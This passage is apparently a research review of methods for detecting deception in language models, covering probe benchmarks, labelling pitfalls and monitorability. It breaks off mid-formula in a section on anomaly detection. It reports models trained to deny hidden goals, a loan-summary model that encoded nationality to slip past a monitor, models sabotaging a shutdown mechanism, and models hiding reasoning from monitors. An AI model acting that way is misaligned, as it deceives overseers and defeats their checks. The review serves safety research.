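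In the hardest dataset, the model claims not to know the answers to questions about hazardous subjects, such as biological weapons, although it has answered them correctly elsewhere. According to Al Zami and colleagues, the benchmark's own probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether a different kind of probe would help. They compared several on four of the datasets, using a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. These are the AUROCs of an ordinary linear probe at two depths, beside those of a probe trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half:

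| What the model lies about | Trained elsewhere, 20% of the way through the model | Trained elsewhere, 66% of the way through | Trained on the same dataset, both depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 and 0.82 |
| Whether it knows a hazardous answer | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 and 0.95 |

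The probe trained on other data averaged 0.47, and the one trained on the same data averaged 0.93. Nonlinear probes, one of which averaged 0.42, did no better than linear ones. Reading a deeper layer improved the results on some datasets and worsened them on others.

It is tempting to conclude that the model's activations distinguish lies from honest answers in every case, and that researchers only have to find the right direction. But a probe trained and tested on the same dataset can use anything that happens to differ between its lies and its honest answers. Al Zami and colleagues found a good example in Llama's answers about hazardous knowledge. Of 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowing something, compared with only 135 of 2,000 honest answers. A rule that calls every denial a lie therefore catches 89.9% of the lies and wrongly flags 6.8% of the honest answers. For a yes-or-no rule like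 this,

AUROC = (1 + recall − false alarm rate) / 2 = (1 + 0.899 − 0.068) / 2 ≈ 0.916

The rule uses no activations, and its score is close to the 0.94 and 0.95 in the table's last row. Those two scores come from a different model, but they may well reflect little more than wording.

A probe that generally scores lies higher than honest answers can still fail to flag them. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on paired instructions and read it at Llama's middle layer, where it had an AUROC of 0.936 on the same hazardous questions but flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold. This can happen because the threshold is set using ordinary requests. If a hazardous subject lowers the scores of all answers, the lies may still score higher than the honest answers without reaching the threshold. Even with a separate 1% threshold for each dataset, the best detector caught only 47%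 of Llama's lies on average.

The same thing probably explains part of the drop in performance Cooney found on models trained to keep secrets. When prompts told ordinary models to lie, Apollo's type of probe had a median AUROC of 0.91 and a balanced accuracy of 0.85. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so a probe that never flags anything scores 0.5.) On the secret-keeping models, the AUROC fell to 0.75 and the balanced accuracy to 0.52. The probe could still rank many lies above honest answers, but its flags would have been almost useless to an auditor.

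Cooney thinks it is still plausible that lie detectors will provide one clue among many in an audit, for which a moderate signal is enough. But Cooney thinks current methods are far from supporting confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that there is at least a 95% probability that it does not believe it has a certain goal.

### Why a perfect score can mislead

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained a linear probe on a small Qwen model using honest answers and lies about 12 facts in one subject, then tested it on two other subjects. The probe separated lies from honest answers perfectly (AUROC 1.0) in all six train-test combinations of geography, science and history. It appears to detect lying in general.

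However, every lie came after a prompt that invited the model to play a fiction game, and every honest answer came after a short, direct question. A probe that only detected role-play would also score 1.0. Moving from capital cities to chemical symbols doesn't test this, because the game stays the same. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned the structure of the prompts. A stricter test would train the probe on the fiction game and test it on lies prompted in some other way. Nyoma ran this test only while also changing the model, and the average AUROC was 0.821. This is good evidence that the probe had learned more than the prompt template, though the score is much less impressive than 1.0.

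A perfect score on a new subject therefore proves little if the lies are still of the same kind. Researchers at a FAR.AI workshop in February 2026 seem to have drawn the same lesson. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports that 12 of the 15 who voted thought a detector paper must document how its method carries over to other data. They also wanted authors to specify exactly what a method is supposed to detect. The group that discussed datasets considered simple transcripts of models lying when told to too easy to be informative.

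### One detector or many?

Perhaps probes carry over so badly because no single thing inside a model corresponds to deception. Natarajan and colleagues investigated this by training 2,000 probes in different ways on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. The choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer read, 2.5% for the facts the model stated and 0.6% for the tokens averaged over. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

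These shares depend partly on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they tried only three layers. Still, reconsidering the words "pretend you are a deceptive person" is probably a better first step toward improving a probe than collecting more facts.

Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, bluffs, forgery and concealment, along with 34 other ways of phrasing the difference between honesty and dishonesty. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets:

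| Choice of probe | Average AUROC | Gain over Apollo's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's original instructions | 0.689 | – |
| The single best probe, chosen on a small validation set | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| The best of the 16 types for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results | 0.797 | +0.108 |

The last row overstates what a developer could achieve, because the highest of 16 noisy scores is partly luck. The researchers tested this by splitting each dataset in half and picking the best probe on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. So the match between probes and types of deception is real, but less reliable than the table suggests. When the researchers generated new tests for each of the 16 types, the matching probe beat the one with Apollo's instructions for 12 of them, but was among the three best probes for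 only eight. Many of the probes did well on some types, which suggests there is also a general signal of deceptive intent.

In one of their examples, a model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully. The original probe, which is badly matched to this case, flags the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions about overt lies does not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may react when a model departs from its role, which here means telling the truth. On the dataset where such cases were common, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.374 and the best matched probe had 0.697, which is still poor.

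They conclude that organisations should decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it. This modestly supports the theory-first view, since the builder has to say what to look for before starting. But a one-sentence description was enough, and they discovered how much it mattered only by training 2,000 probes.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for the useful signal in a single probe's training data. They trained probes on role-played deception in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on sandbagging and two versions of the insider trading scenario. They reduced the activations to the 100 directions along which the role-play data varied most. These directions contained enough information to detect deception in the test scenarios, since probes trained on those scenarios using only the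 100 directions had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.95. The probe trained on role-plays reached only 0.706 on the trader's report and 0.606 on sandbagging.

Yoo and Skapars then searched for a subset of the 100 directions that would also work outside the role-plays. They still fitted the weights on role-plays but used labelled answers from the test scenario to choose the subset. Using only 8 to 15 directions raised the AUROC to 0.929 on the trader's report and 0.832 on sandbagging. Keeping the directions that the original probe had weighted most heavily did not produce a similar improvement. Apparently, the probe had relied on features specific to the role-plays when better ones were available.

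A developer watching for a new kind of deception has no labelled answers to guide such a search. So Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the examples at both ends of each direction, describe the contrast in words and rate how well it was likely to generalise. A probe that used only the 19 top-rated directions scored 0.881 on the trader's report, closing 78% of the gap to the guided search, and 0.662 on sandbagging, closing 25%. The experiment covers only one small model and one training set, but it shows that an ordinary verbal understanding of deception can partly replace labelled data, without anyone defining the concept precisely.

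As a third remedy, Al Zami and colleagues had a model play deceptive and honest characters, averaged its activations for each group, and used the difference between the averages as a detector. On Llama, the detector had an average AUROC of 0.916 across datasets, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. It also did better than those probes on two of the other three models but failed on the third, Qwen. However, when lies and honest denials had the same wording, the detector did no better on Llama than the best random directions, so on questions about the model's own knowledge it was mostly responding to wording.

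They also tried their methods on data from Aletheia's Quest, a public lie-detection competition. On the eight datasets they could use, their main detector would have come 16th of 30, while a plain probe trained on paired instructions would have come fifth. In the contest for methods with access to the model's internals, the winner used the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript.

### FAR.AI's case for reading activations

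FAR.AI's researchers think the failures are a reason to build better probes. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* gives their argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. A model that deceives strategically has to keep its story consistent, lie only when it is unlikely to be caught, and invent plausible excuses.
2. To do this, it probably needs an internal representation of the truth and of the fact that it is hiding it.
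3. That evidence may appear nowhere in the text. The team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in its answers about physics and to deny having any such goal, so a monitor that reads only the denials has nothing to go on.
4. A monitor that reads text is usually another language model, which may be too weak to see through a clever excuse or may not be trustworthy itself. The team built one that judged safety accurately except when it read its own answers about biological weapons, which it always passed. A linear probe has no goals, so it can't collude with anyone.

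The second step is the least certain. The team concedes that a model could learn to answer "no" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned, in which case there may be no representation of a lie to find. The team also notes that linear probes can extract only what a model represents linearly, and that training may settle on the wrong feature. It adds that text monitors may handle unfamiliar cases better than a probe trained from scratch, because language models have broad knowledge of the world. The team wanted better ways to validate probes, more capable probes, direct comparisons with text monitors, and much larger and more varied datasets. It is also unclear how well probes would work if developers trained a model against them.

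### More varied lies

Seven months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues published results on several of these gaps. Their dataset contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, none larger than 8,000. For about three-quarters of the transcripts, they took examples from existing datasets and added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is a lie after a false answer and honest after a true one, and "No" is the reverse. To succeed, a probe therefore has to relate the reply to what came before, rather than just recognise the word "yes" or detect that the model lied earlier in the conversation. They also balanced the labels exactly and controlled for length. This design directly remedies the weakness in *Rift*, where one kind of prompt always went with lies.

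The probes got better at detecting sabotage by AI agents as the training set grew from 3,000 transcripts to about 153,000, with no sign of levelling off. They also worked far better on large models than on the smallest ones. On the largest model, Kimi K3, more elaborate probes, which combine activations from many layers and tokens, reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for linear probes. On the other large models they made little difference to this measure, and Moustafa and colleagues had found much the same with their own more expressive probes.

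In the training transcripts, the context shows that the statement is false. To test whether the probes would also catch lies that nobody could recognise from the text, Hollinsworth and colleagues put 90 politically sensitive questions to six models developed in China, which often repeat their government's position. The probes separated the falsehoods from truthful answers with AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. No researcher had trained these models to lie for the experiment, which makes the result more persuasive than most. But another language model judged the answers, and the test left out every answer it placed between clearly truthful and clearly deceptive, where real answers often fall.

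They also tested eight models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, seven of which came from Cooney. The probes had to distinguish a model's false denials of its own goal from its true denials of other goals. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that hid their knowledge of the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately underperformed at maths. Most of these scores are much higher than the median of 0.75 for Cooney's best probes, although the two teams set up their tests differently.

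A comparison by Hollinsworth and colleagues weakens this result. They asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", without reading its activations. The median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their most elaborate probe. So these models did carry information about their lies, but on this test a probe wasn't needed to extract it. In the sabotage tests, however, for every agent, the best probe caught more than the question did at a 1% false alarm rate.

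The eighth model, which the team trained itself, raises a more basic problem. When the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer, the model recommended renting computers from a fictional company called Bird Labs and denied having this goal. The probe caught 94% of these denials with a 2% false alarm rate. When the prompt identified the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally and still denied having the goal, but the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, no more than its false alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free customers may not "believe" it has the goal.

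An auditor who asked about hidden goals only in the free setting would have passed the model, because it would have denied having any and the probe would have raised no alarm. More training data may not fix this, because the probe may have been right that the model wasn't lying at that moment. The team concluded that ambitious audits before release must wait for a better understanding of such characters. This is one of the few cases in which detector builders have reported being held back by a missing concept rather than missing data.

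False alarms are a more ordinary problem. After each step, the team appended a question and ran the probe on the answer. In the longer agent runs, a general question about misaligned actions caused too many false alarms, so they asked specifically about "a hidden side task". In real use, someone would have to guess which misbehaviour to ask about. The team also set each detector's threshold on the same innocent steps they used to test it. That is fair for comparing detectors, but Apollo's experience suggests that recall could be quite different when a developer must fix the threshold in advance.

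### Why Google's probes reached users first

Google's probes for Gemini have an easier target. Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which a person can usually label by reading them, without knowing what Gemini believes. Labeling still takes some skill, because a request to attack a system can look much like a request to defend one. The team trained the probes on both real attack requests and harmless requests that were easily mistaken for them.

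The probes did badly on long prompts, where averaging the scores over all tokens can dilute a short harmful passage. If 20 tokens score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 1 in a prompt of 100 tokens but 0.01 in a prompt of 10,000. Training on long prompts would have helped, but it would have cost more than ten times as much. So Kramár and colleagues designed probes that use the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, and these can find the passage however much harmless text surrounds it.

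Their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The probes did little to stop attackers who kept adapting their prompts until one got through. Google still deployed probes based on this work, presumably because a filter that stops many attackers at almost no cost is worth having.

Here the detector-first method worked as its supporters describe. The team measured a failure, traced it to one step in the calculation and changed that step, and they could check the result because the labels were reliable. But when a deception probe scores poorly on a new dataset, the probe may be faulty, or the model may not have been lying, as with the free customers of Bird Labs.

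Probes therefore seem likely to be deployed sooner where people can label the target without knowing the model's beliefs. Hollinsworth and colleagues made their progress by moving toward such targets, training mostly on statements that anyone can check against the transcript. But Google's deployment is only one case, and it differs from deception detection in other ways. Companies already receive harmful requests, which gives them a reason to act now, and they know what to do when a probe flags one. If labelling is the main obstacle, developers will probably adopt probes for sabotage by agents, which is visible in the agent's actions, before they adopt probes for hidden beliefs.

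In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues said the leading monitoring methods read a model's text, and they urged developers to add probes for any model that might be dangerous, such as one with strong hacking abilities. Outsiders can't easily tell how far developers already do this. In March, FAR.AI's deception team had asked developers to reveal more about how they check their models for honesty and whether they care most about a detector's speed, accuracy or false alarms.

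## Can a deception detector be tested before deception is defined?

Hollinsworth and colleagues couldn't tell whether their probe had missed lies their model told free customers or whether the model hadn't lied. Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has co-written two arguments that trace doubts like this to unsolved conceptual problems. One is about building a detector from an understanding of a network's internals, and the other is about testing any detector.

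### From beliefs to circuits

In 2025 Smith and Eleni Angelou pointed out that people describe language models in two different ways. An intentional description explains what a model does by what it believes and wants, as when a programmer says the model thinks the programmer is using a different software package. An algorithmic description sets out the calculations that produce the output. Deception is an intentional notion, because a deceiver acts on beliefs about what somebody else thinks. Interpretability researchers mostly find algorithmic structures, such as circuits and directions in the activations. Smith and Angelou expected that even many more such findings wouldn't yield a reliable deception detector until someone worked out how the two kinds of description are related.

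In the most convenient case, one quantity inside the network matches one intentional state. Refusal seems to work like this. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter et al., 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers found a direction in the activations of several open models that controlled refusal. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, but their scores on general tests barely changed. Researchers can therefore tell whether such a model has decided to refuse by reading one number.

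Smith and Angelou thought it unlikely that every important state would have a single, separate representation. A state might be made up of several simpler ones, a network might represent the same fact in several overlapping ways, or a state might have no separate representation at all. Their example of the last case was a chess program that chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. In some sense the program knows that one move is better than another, but this knowledge lies in the whole search rather than in any single variable.

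The example isn't ideal, because many chess programs do store a score for each move at the end of the search. Smith and colleagues later used a better one, a program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside so that another can attack. An opponent can learn to expect this, even if nothing in the program represents the idea of a discovered attack. Someone who searched the code for that idea would be like the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's visitor, who sees every part of a campus and then asks where the university is.

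If strategic deception turned out to be like this, Smith and Angelou admitted, they didn't know what the research programme should be. In the meantime they proposed breaking it down into capabilities that it probably requires and looking for each one separately:

- a model of the world, including what other people believe and how they will react
- a model of itself, including whether it is in training, in testing or in use
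- a model of the particular user
- the ability to pursue a goal over a long period
- the ability to keep its reasoning hidden

This suggestion is practical because researchers can already study most of these parts in existing models. But an honest assistant needs most of them too. A good tutor, for example, has to model what a pupil wrongly believes. Finding all the parts therefore wouldn't be enough to show that a model is deceiving anyone.

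One reader of the argument worried about "the perfect being the enemy of the good". Researchers had already, in at least some cases, used interpretability tools to catch a model saying one thing while believing another. The reader thought researchers could make progress on particular states without first having a general account of how algorithms give rise to such states.

Smith replied that they didn't disagree very much. He had been thinking of detectors that depend on finding the circuit or representation responsible for deception, and he wasn't sure that building a supervised probe for a particular bad behaviour required solving the problem. This is a large concession, because most of the deception detectors built so far are supervised probes. His one reservation was that even a simple probe requires someone to decide what counts as lying, and that a lie involves a belief.

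Angelou conceded less, arguing that even if every dangerous state has a neat representation, researchers may not find it before models can carry out a deceptive plan. She also feared that talk of progress without a general account would encourage people to build dangerous systems before one existed. The reader accepted that risk but preferred to state the evidence plainly, whatever others might conclude from it.

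### Was it a habit?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda published a paper on Smith's reservation in November 2025. They called designing tests for deception detectors the field's main bottleneck, because researchers have to label each example before they can score a detector on it.

They adapted a scale from research on animals to explain what they wanted labels for. A stick insect's deception is passive, because its body misleads predators and the insect can't stop it from doing so. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may only have learned that whining gets the door opened, which would be conditioned deception. A poker player's bluff is tactical, because the player is acting on a belief about what the opponent will think.

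Smith and colleagues wanted detectors for tactical deception. Developers can usually measure simpler kinds of deception, such as flattery, and train them away, but a model that deceives strategically may undermine the measurement.

Someone could test the dog by looking plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining the same way, it is probably acting out of habit. Researchers can test models similarly by changing what the target believes, or what the model stands to gain, and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

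They seldom have this evidence when they assign labels. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, which another copy of the model then approved or rejected. Training rewarded favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which got the information past the monitor. It might have planned this, or training might have given it a habit of criticising some applicants more than others. Smith and colleagues guessed that it was a habit, because the task was so narrow, but thought someone would have to investigate to be sure.

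### Was it a performance?

Many deception tests put the model in a story. MASK, a benchmark that measures how readily models lie, includes a prompt in which the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. An incident has occurred that only the agent knows about, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins. MASK would label this reply dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubted that the model was trying to convince anyone of anything, any more than an actor is.

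The researchers asked several Google models whether they would be likely to see such prompts in real use. All except Gemma, a smaller open model, rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. Because that question might have suggested that some prompts were fake, the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of each prompt's author. It very often guessed AI researcher for the MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones. This is fairly good evidence that Gemini can recognise the fiction when asked about it. It is less clear whether it had recognised the fiction while playing the secret service agent.

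A model may also say something false because it interprets the prompt as an instruction to do so. An early version of one Liars' Bench dataset included a question about how someone might have modified a virus to evade the immune system. The prompt also included a statement that the right answer would help the user build a weapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A labelling rule based only on the letter would count this as deception, even though the model had told the user what it was doing.

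### Had the prompt changed the model's mind?

Researchers often find out what a model believes in one conversation and assume that it believes the same thing in another. Smith and colleagues tested this assumption by telling Gemini, in its system prompt, that it was Qwen, another company's model. When a user asks which model it is, Gemini identifies itself as Qwen. This looks like a simple lie that a monitor reading only the text couldn't catch.

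The researchers then told the model that it could stop role-playing and asked it to describe itself. After a MASK prompt, it nearly always identified itself as Gemini again. After the Qwen prompt, it was very hard to get it to do so without strong evidence or something close to a jailbreak. The same request did work when the system prompt told the model to *pretend* to be Qwen, so it wasn't just obeying its system prompt. The researchers concluded that the original Qwen prompt had probably changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its answer was false but honest.

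A determined liar would also persist under questioning, as Smith and colleagues recognised. Here the model had no obvious reason to lie, so a changed belief seems the better explanation. In a test where the model does have a reason to lie, the same evidence would be much harder to interpret.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Labelling role-play as deception can make a worse detector look better. Suppose a test set contains 100 honest replies and 100 labelled deceptive, of which 40 are real attempts to deceive and 60 are role-play. A detector that gives high scores only to role-play would catch 60 of the replies labelled deceptive, while one that gives high scores only to real deception would catch 40.

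| Detector | Real deception caught | Role-play flagged | Measured recall | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up only real deception | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 40% | 0.70 |
| Picks up only role-play | 0 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 60% | 0.80 |

Replies that a detector doesn't flag get the same score as the honest ones, and AUROC counts a tie as half, so the perfect detector's AUROC is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. A team that chose by either measure would reject the perfect detector. Collecting a million more examples in the same way wouldn't help, because the proportions would stay the same.

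### Ways round the problem

Smith and colleagues considered several ways to avoid judging a model's intentions. The most popular is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, as Hollinsworth and colleagues later did. Such statements are easier to collect than examples of strategic deception. Smith and colleagues thought a good detector of these statements might also catch strategic deceivers if testers ran it on answers to follow-up questions.

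But the same difficulties recur. A model trained to give wrong answers after a cue may have learned that the cue changes which answer is right. It is also unclear whether a line in a play counts as a false statement. A prompt can still change what the model believes. Smith had raised another difficulty in the discussion of his earlier argument with Angelou. A bullshitter tells listeners what they want to hear without knowing or caring whether it is true, so a detector for known falsehoods could miss bullshitting.

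Another approach is to give the model a belief on purpose. Developers can write many documents that treat an invented claim as fact, train the model on them, and then look for cases where it denies the claim. They still have to check that the model believes the claim, and one study that Smith and colleagues cite found mixed results, especially for implausible claims. If developers also train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer check by asking. Smith and colleagues thought the most promising choice was a belief that affects the model's behavior, such as one about the user's gender that changes its advice.

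Researchers could also study models that work as agents, whose actions may contradict what they say. Smith and colleagues were optimistic about this, but warned that behaviour in realistic settings has even more possible explanations. *Position* gives the example of an experiment in which some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, apparently to preserve themselves. Nanda and another researcher investigated and found that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. They had to study the case closely to reach this conclusion, but they didn't need a theory of self-preservation.

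Finally, people could train detectors on simple lies and hope that they also catch strategic ones. Smith and colleagues objected that nobody could tell whether this had worked, though they didn't claim it would fail. A developer would want to know whether the detector worked before holding back a product because of an alarm.

### Labels from written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes they write that they intend to deceive. In 2025 Smith and colleagues considered such a statement nearly unambiguous. They thought labels based on written reasoning were sound for the models of the time, which struggled to carry out complicated plans without writing them down.

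But such labels favour detectors that only recognise a written plan. If a model deceives without writing anything incriminating, researchers who rely on its reasoning will label it honest.

The risk of mistaking deceivers for honest models has grown since then. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, reports tests suggesting that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. One is their need to write out their working. Without doing so, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The hardest problems earlier models solved this way would take such a student about six minutes.

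Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on this work, that some of the changes came faster than they had expected. The trend will probably continue, since developers are always trying to improve how well a model predicts text after its initial training, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this to the ability to reason without writing.

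Solving a maths problem is different from planning a deception, and AISI had no figures on how often models leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use. Still, the results make the absence of a written plan to deceive weaker evidence of honesty, although the presence of one is still good evidence of deception. Test sets that rely on written reasoning will therefore probably contain more and more deceptive replies labelled as honest. If a probe flags one, researchers will count it as a false alarm.

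### A formal definition and the loan model

A formal definition might seem the natural remedy. Francis Ward and colleagues proposed one in 2023 that depends only on behaviour, and Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate it. An agent S deceives another agent T about a statement φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
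3. S does not believe that φ is true.

Under this definition, an agent believes φ if it acts as though it observes φ to be true and would act differently if it observed φ to be false. S intends an outcome if it chose its policy in order to bring that outcome about. The test is whether some other policy would suit S just as well if the outcome were guaranteed.

In the loan experiment, S is the model that writes the summaries, T is the monitor, and φ is "This summary gives no clue to the applicant's nationality." The monitor would block the summary if it noticed a clue, but it lets the summary through, so it believes φ. φ is false because the critical tone is a clue. The summarising model doesn't act as though φ were true, since it earns its reward by passing the clue on. The third condition requires only that the model not believe φ, so it would hold even if the model had no view about φ.

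The remaining question is whether the model intends to deceive the monitor. If the monitor were certain to approve every summary, stating the nationality openly would earn just as much reward, which suggests that the model uses critical language to get past the monitor. But this depends on what "choosing a policy" means for a neural network. If approval had been guaranteed during training, the training process would have had no reason to prefer the indirect wording. The finished model, however, might keep writing the same way even after being told that the monitor was off, like the dog that keeps whining at a sceptical owner. So the model deceives the monitor if the choice took place during training, but it may not if the choice has to take place when the model writes the summary.

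The definition therefore doesn't settle whether the loan model has a strategy or a habit. It does isolate the disagreement and suggest an experiment: turn the monitor off, tell the model, and read its next hundred summaries. But a researcher could have come up with the same experiment without the definition, just by thinking about dogs. The definition is more useful when two teams disagree about a label, because they can use it to find which condition they interpret differently.

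Other definitions would give other labels. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, deliberately leaves intention out of its definition and counts a system as deceptive if its signals cause false beliefs and lead the receiver to act in ways that benefit the system. By that standard, the loan model clearly deceives the monitor, and a stick insect presumably deceives a bird. The definition is a reasonable target for someone who wants to prevent harm from all kinds of misleading outputs, but a detector could do very well on it and still miss the strategic deception that Smith and colleagues care about.

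### The criticism of human terms

Some researchers think the problem starts with describing models in human terms. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, when scientists read too much into striking anecdotes. The paper reserves the word "deception" for cases where a model gives false information but internally represents the truth accurately. It recommends using the word cautiously when experiments can't establish both.

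Gupta and colleagues turned this kind of criticism into a checklist. They want researchers to state which of three claims they are making: that a model behaves in a certain way, that the behaviour has harmful effects, or that a particular cause inside or outside the model produces the behaviour. They argue that a paper that uses the word "deception" seems to make a claim about causes, even if the researchers only counted how often something happened.

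They also tested two of Apollo's probes on replies that contain falsehoods but aren't meant to fool anyone. The probes flagged between 87% and 100% of the replies in which a Llama model was being sarcastic, playing a game that allows only wrong answers, or reciting a line as an actor. Their false alarm rates were below 36% when the model was paraphrasing or translating someone else's lie, or playing an alien who had just arrived on Earth. When the model played a medieval peasant, the probe trained on role-plays flagged 96% of the replies and the probe trained on paired instructions flagged 4%.

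Gupta and colleagues concluded that these probes can't tell a lie from a harmless line in a script. This is right if the goal is to detect an intention to deceive. But the statements in the wrong-answers game are still lies in the sense that most detector papers use, so a team that wanted a falsehood detector could count the same 87% to 100% as a good result. Researchers can therefore build and test a probe without agreeing on a definition of deception, but they can't say whether the probe passed.

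Other faults in deception tests have nothing to do with definitions. Gupta and colleagues checked the 150 scenarios in the DeceptionBench benchmark and found that 27 had at least one version that left out the fact the model was supposed to hide. In one, the user asks the model to show the tax authority a certificate for a $50,000 donation, but the prompt doesn't include the fact that the user never made the donation. The benchmark's creators had reported 97.1% agreement with human judges.

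Smith and colleagues found a different kind of error in MASK. An assistant working for a church admitted that the staff knew about a rodent infestation, but invented the detail that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary. MASK marked the reply as honest because the one statement it checked was true. Anyone who read the transcripts carefully could find these mistakes.

The strongest objection to such standards is that the stakes may be too high to wait for better evidence. Demands for more proof have delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify monitoring a model or investigating further, and ask only that researchers not present it as settled. This seems a sensible compromise for detectors, and it fits Cooney's view that a moderately good lie detector could still provide one clue among many in an audit.

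### How much clarity does a test need?

A valid test needs a rule for labelling examples, and the rule has to cover obvious lookalikes such as sarcasm, fiction and honest mistakes. Researchers then need some evidence that the label is correct for the model in each conversation, for example that the model still believes what it is denying. Participants at the 2026 FAR.AI workshop almost unanimously supported requiring every detector paper to explain how the researchers know whether a model is lying.

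None of this requires a complete theory of belief. Smith and colleagues use a practical one, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a system has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps people predict what it will do. They accept that this leaves some questions without an answer. If someone arrives at work and says they left their keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Their coworkers can still tell whether they are lying about having forgotten it.

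Observers can usually infer a belief from a person's or animal's action because they know roughly what the person or animal wants. A chatbot's goals are uncertain, and in an ordinary conversation it only talks. A good test can address both problems by giving the model a clear goal and something to do besides talk.

Researchers can use games to test a deception detector before defining deception, because the rules determine what each player wants. Smith and colleagues suggested having two equally good players compete at a game that rewards lying and giving one of them the detector. Without it, each should win about half the time. If the player with the detector wins 232 of 400 games, or 58%, that is more than three standard errors above 50%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. This test doesn't require anyone to label statements as honest or deceptive. The detector might have learned to recognise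 the role that has to lie rather than the lying itself, so researchers would need to try it on several games.

Smith and colleagues also found that models of the time struggled to lie well in games without first writing out their reasoning. Such lies are easy to detect if the detector can read that reasoning. If newer models can do more without written reasoning, as AISI's tests suggest, these games may now be more informative tests of detectors.

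The workshop participants preferred a harder contest. One team trains a model to carry out a secret deceptive task without setting off a second team's monitor, and the second team may interrogate the model. The first team knows the task, so it can supply most of the labels, though someone would still have to check whether the model had learned a strategy or a habit.

A page of careful definitions and a few control experiments are probably enough for these tests, and researchers can improve both as they go. Showing that a detector would work on a capable model that schemes without being trained or told to is much harder. Researchers need at least one convincing example of such scheming, and even a perfect definition wouldn't give them one. Thermometer makers could boil water whenever they needed a fixed point, but in 2025 Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that no existing model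 deceived anyone strategically in natural settings.

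## What has the theory of mechanistic anomaly detection produced?

People who build deception probes need examples of deception to train on, and have trouble finding ones they can trust. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) could avoid this problem, because a MAD system would learn only from cases where nothing is wrong. ARC made MAD its main approach to ELK in 2022. By late 2026 its researchers had proved theorems about backdoors and written an algorithm that, for some simple networks, estimates the average output with far less computation than sampling. They had not built a MAD system or stated exactly what one would have to do.

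### The normal reason for an output

Christiano's formal version of the idea, which he set out for ARC in late 2022, has only a few parts. A function f turns an input into a number. In the vault example, the input is a situation, and f measures how strongly the model predicts that the cameras will show the diamond in place. D is a set of training cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. An explanation, π, accounts for how f behaves on D in terms of the model's weights and the inputs in D. Given a new input x*, the detector has to estimate how much of the difference

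f(x*) − (average of f over D)

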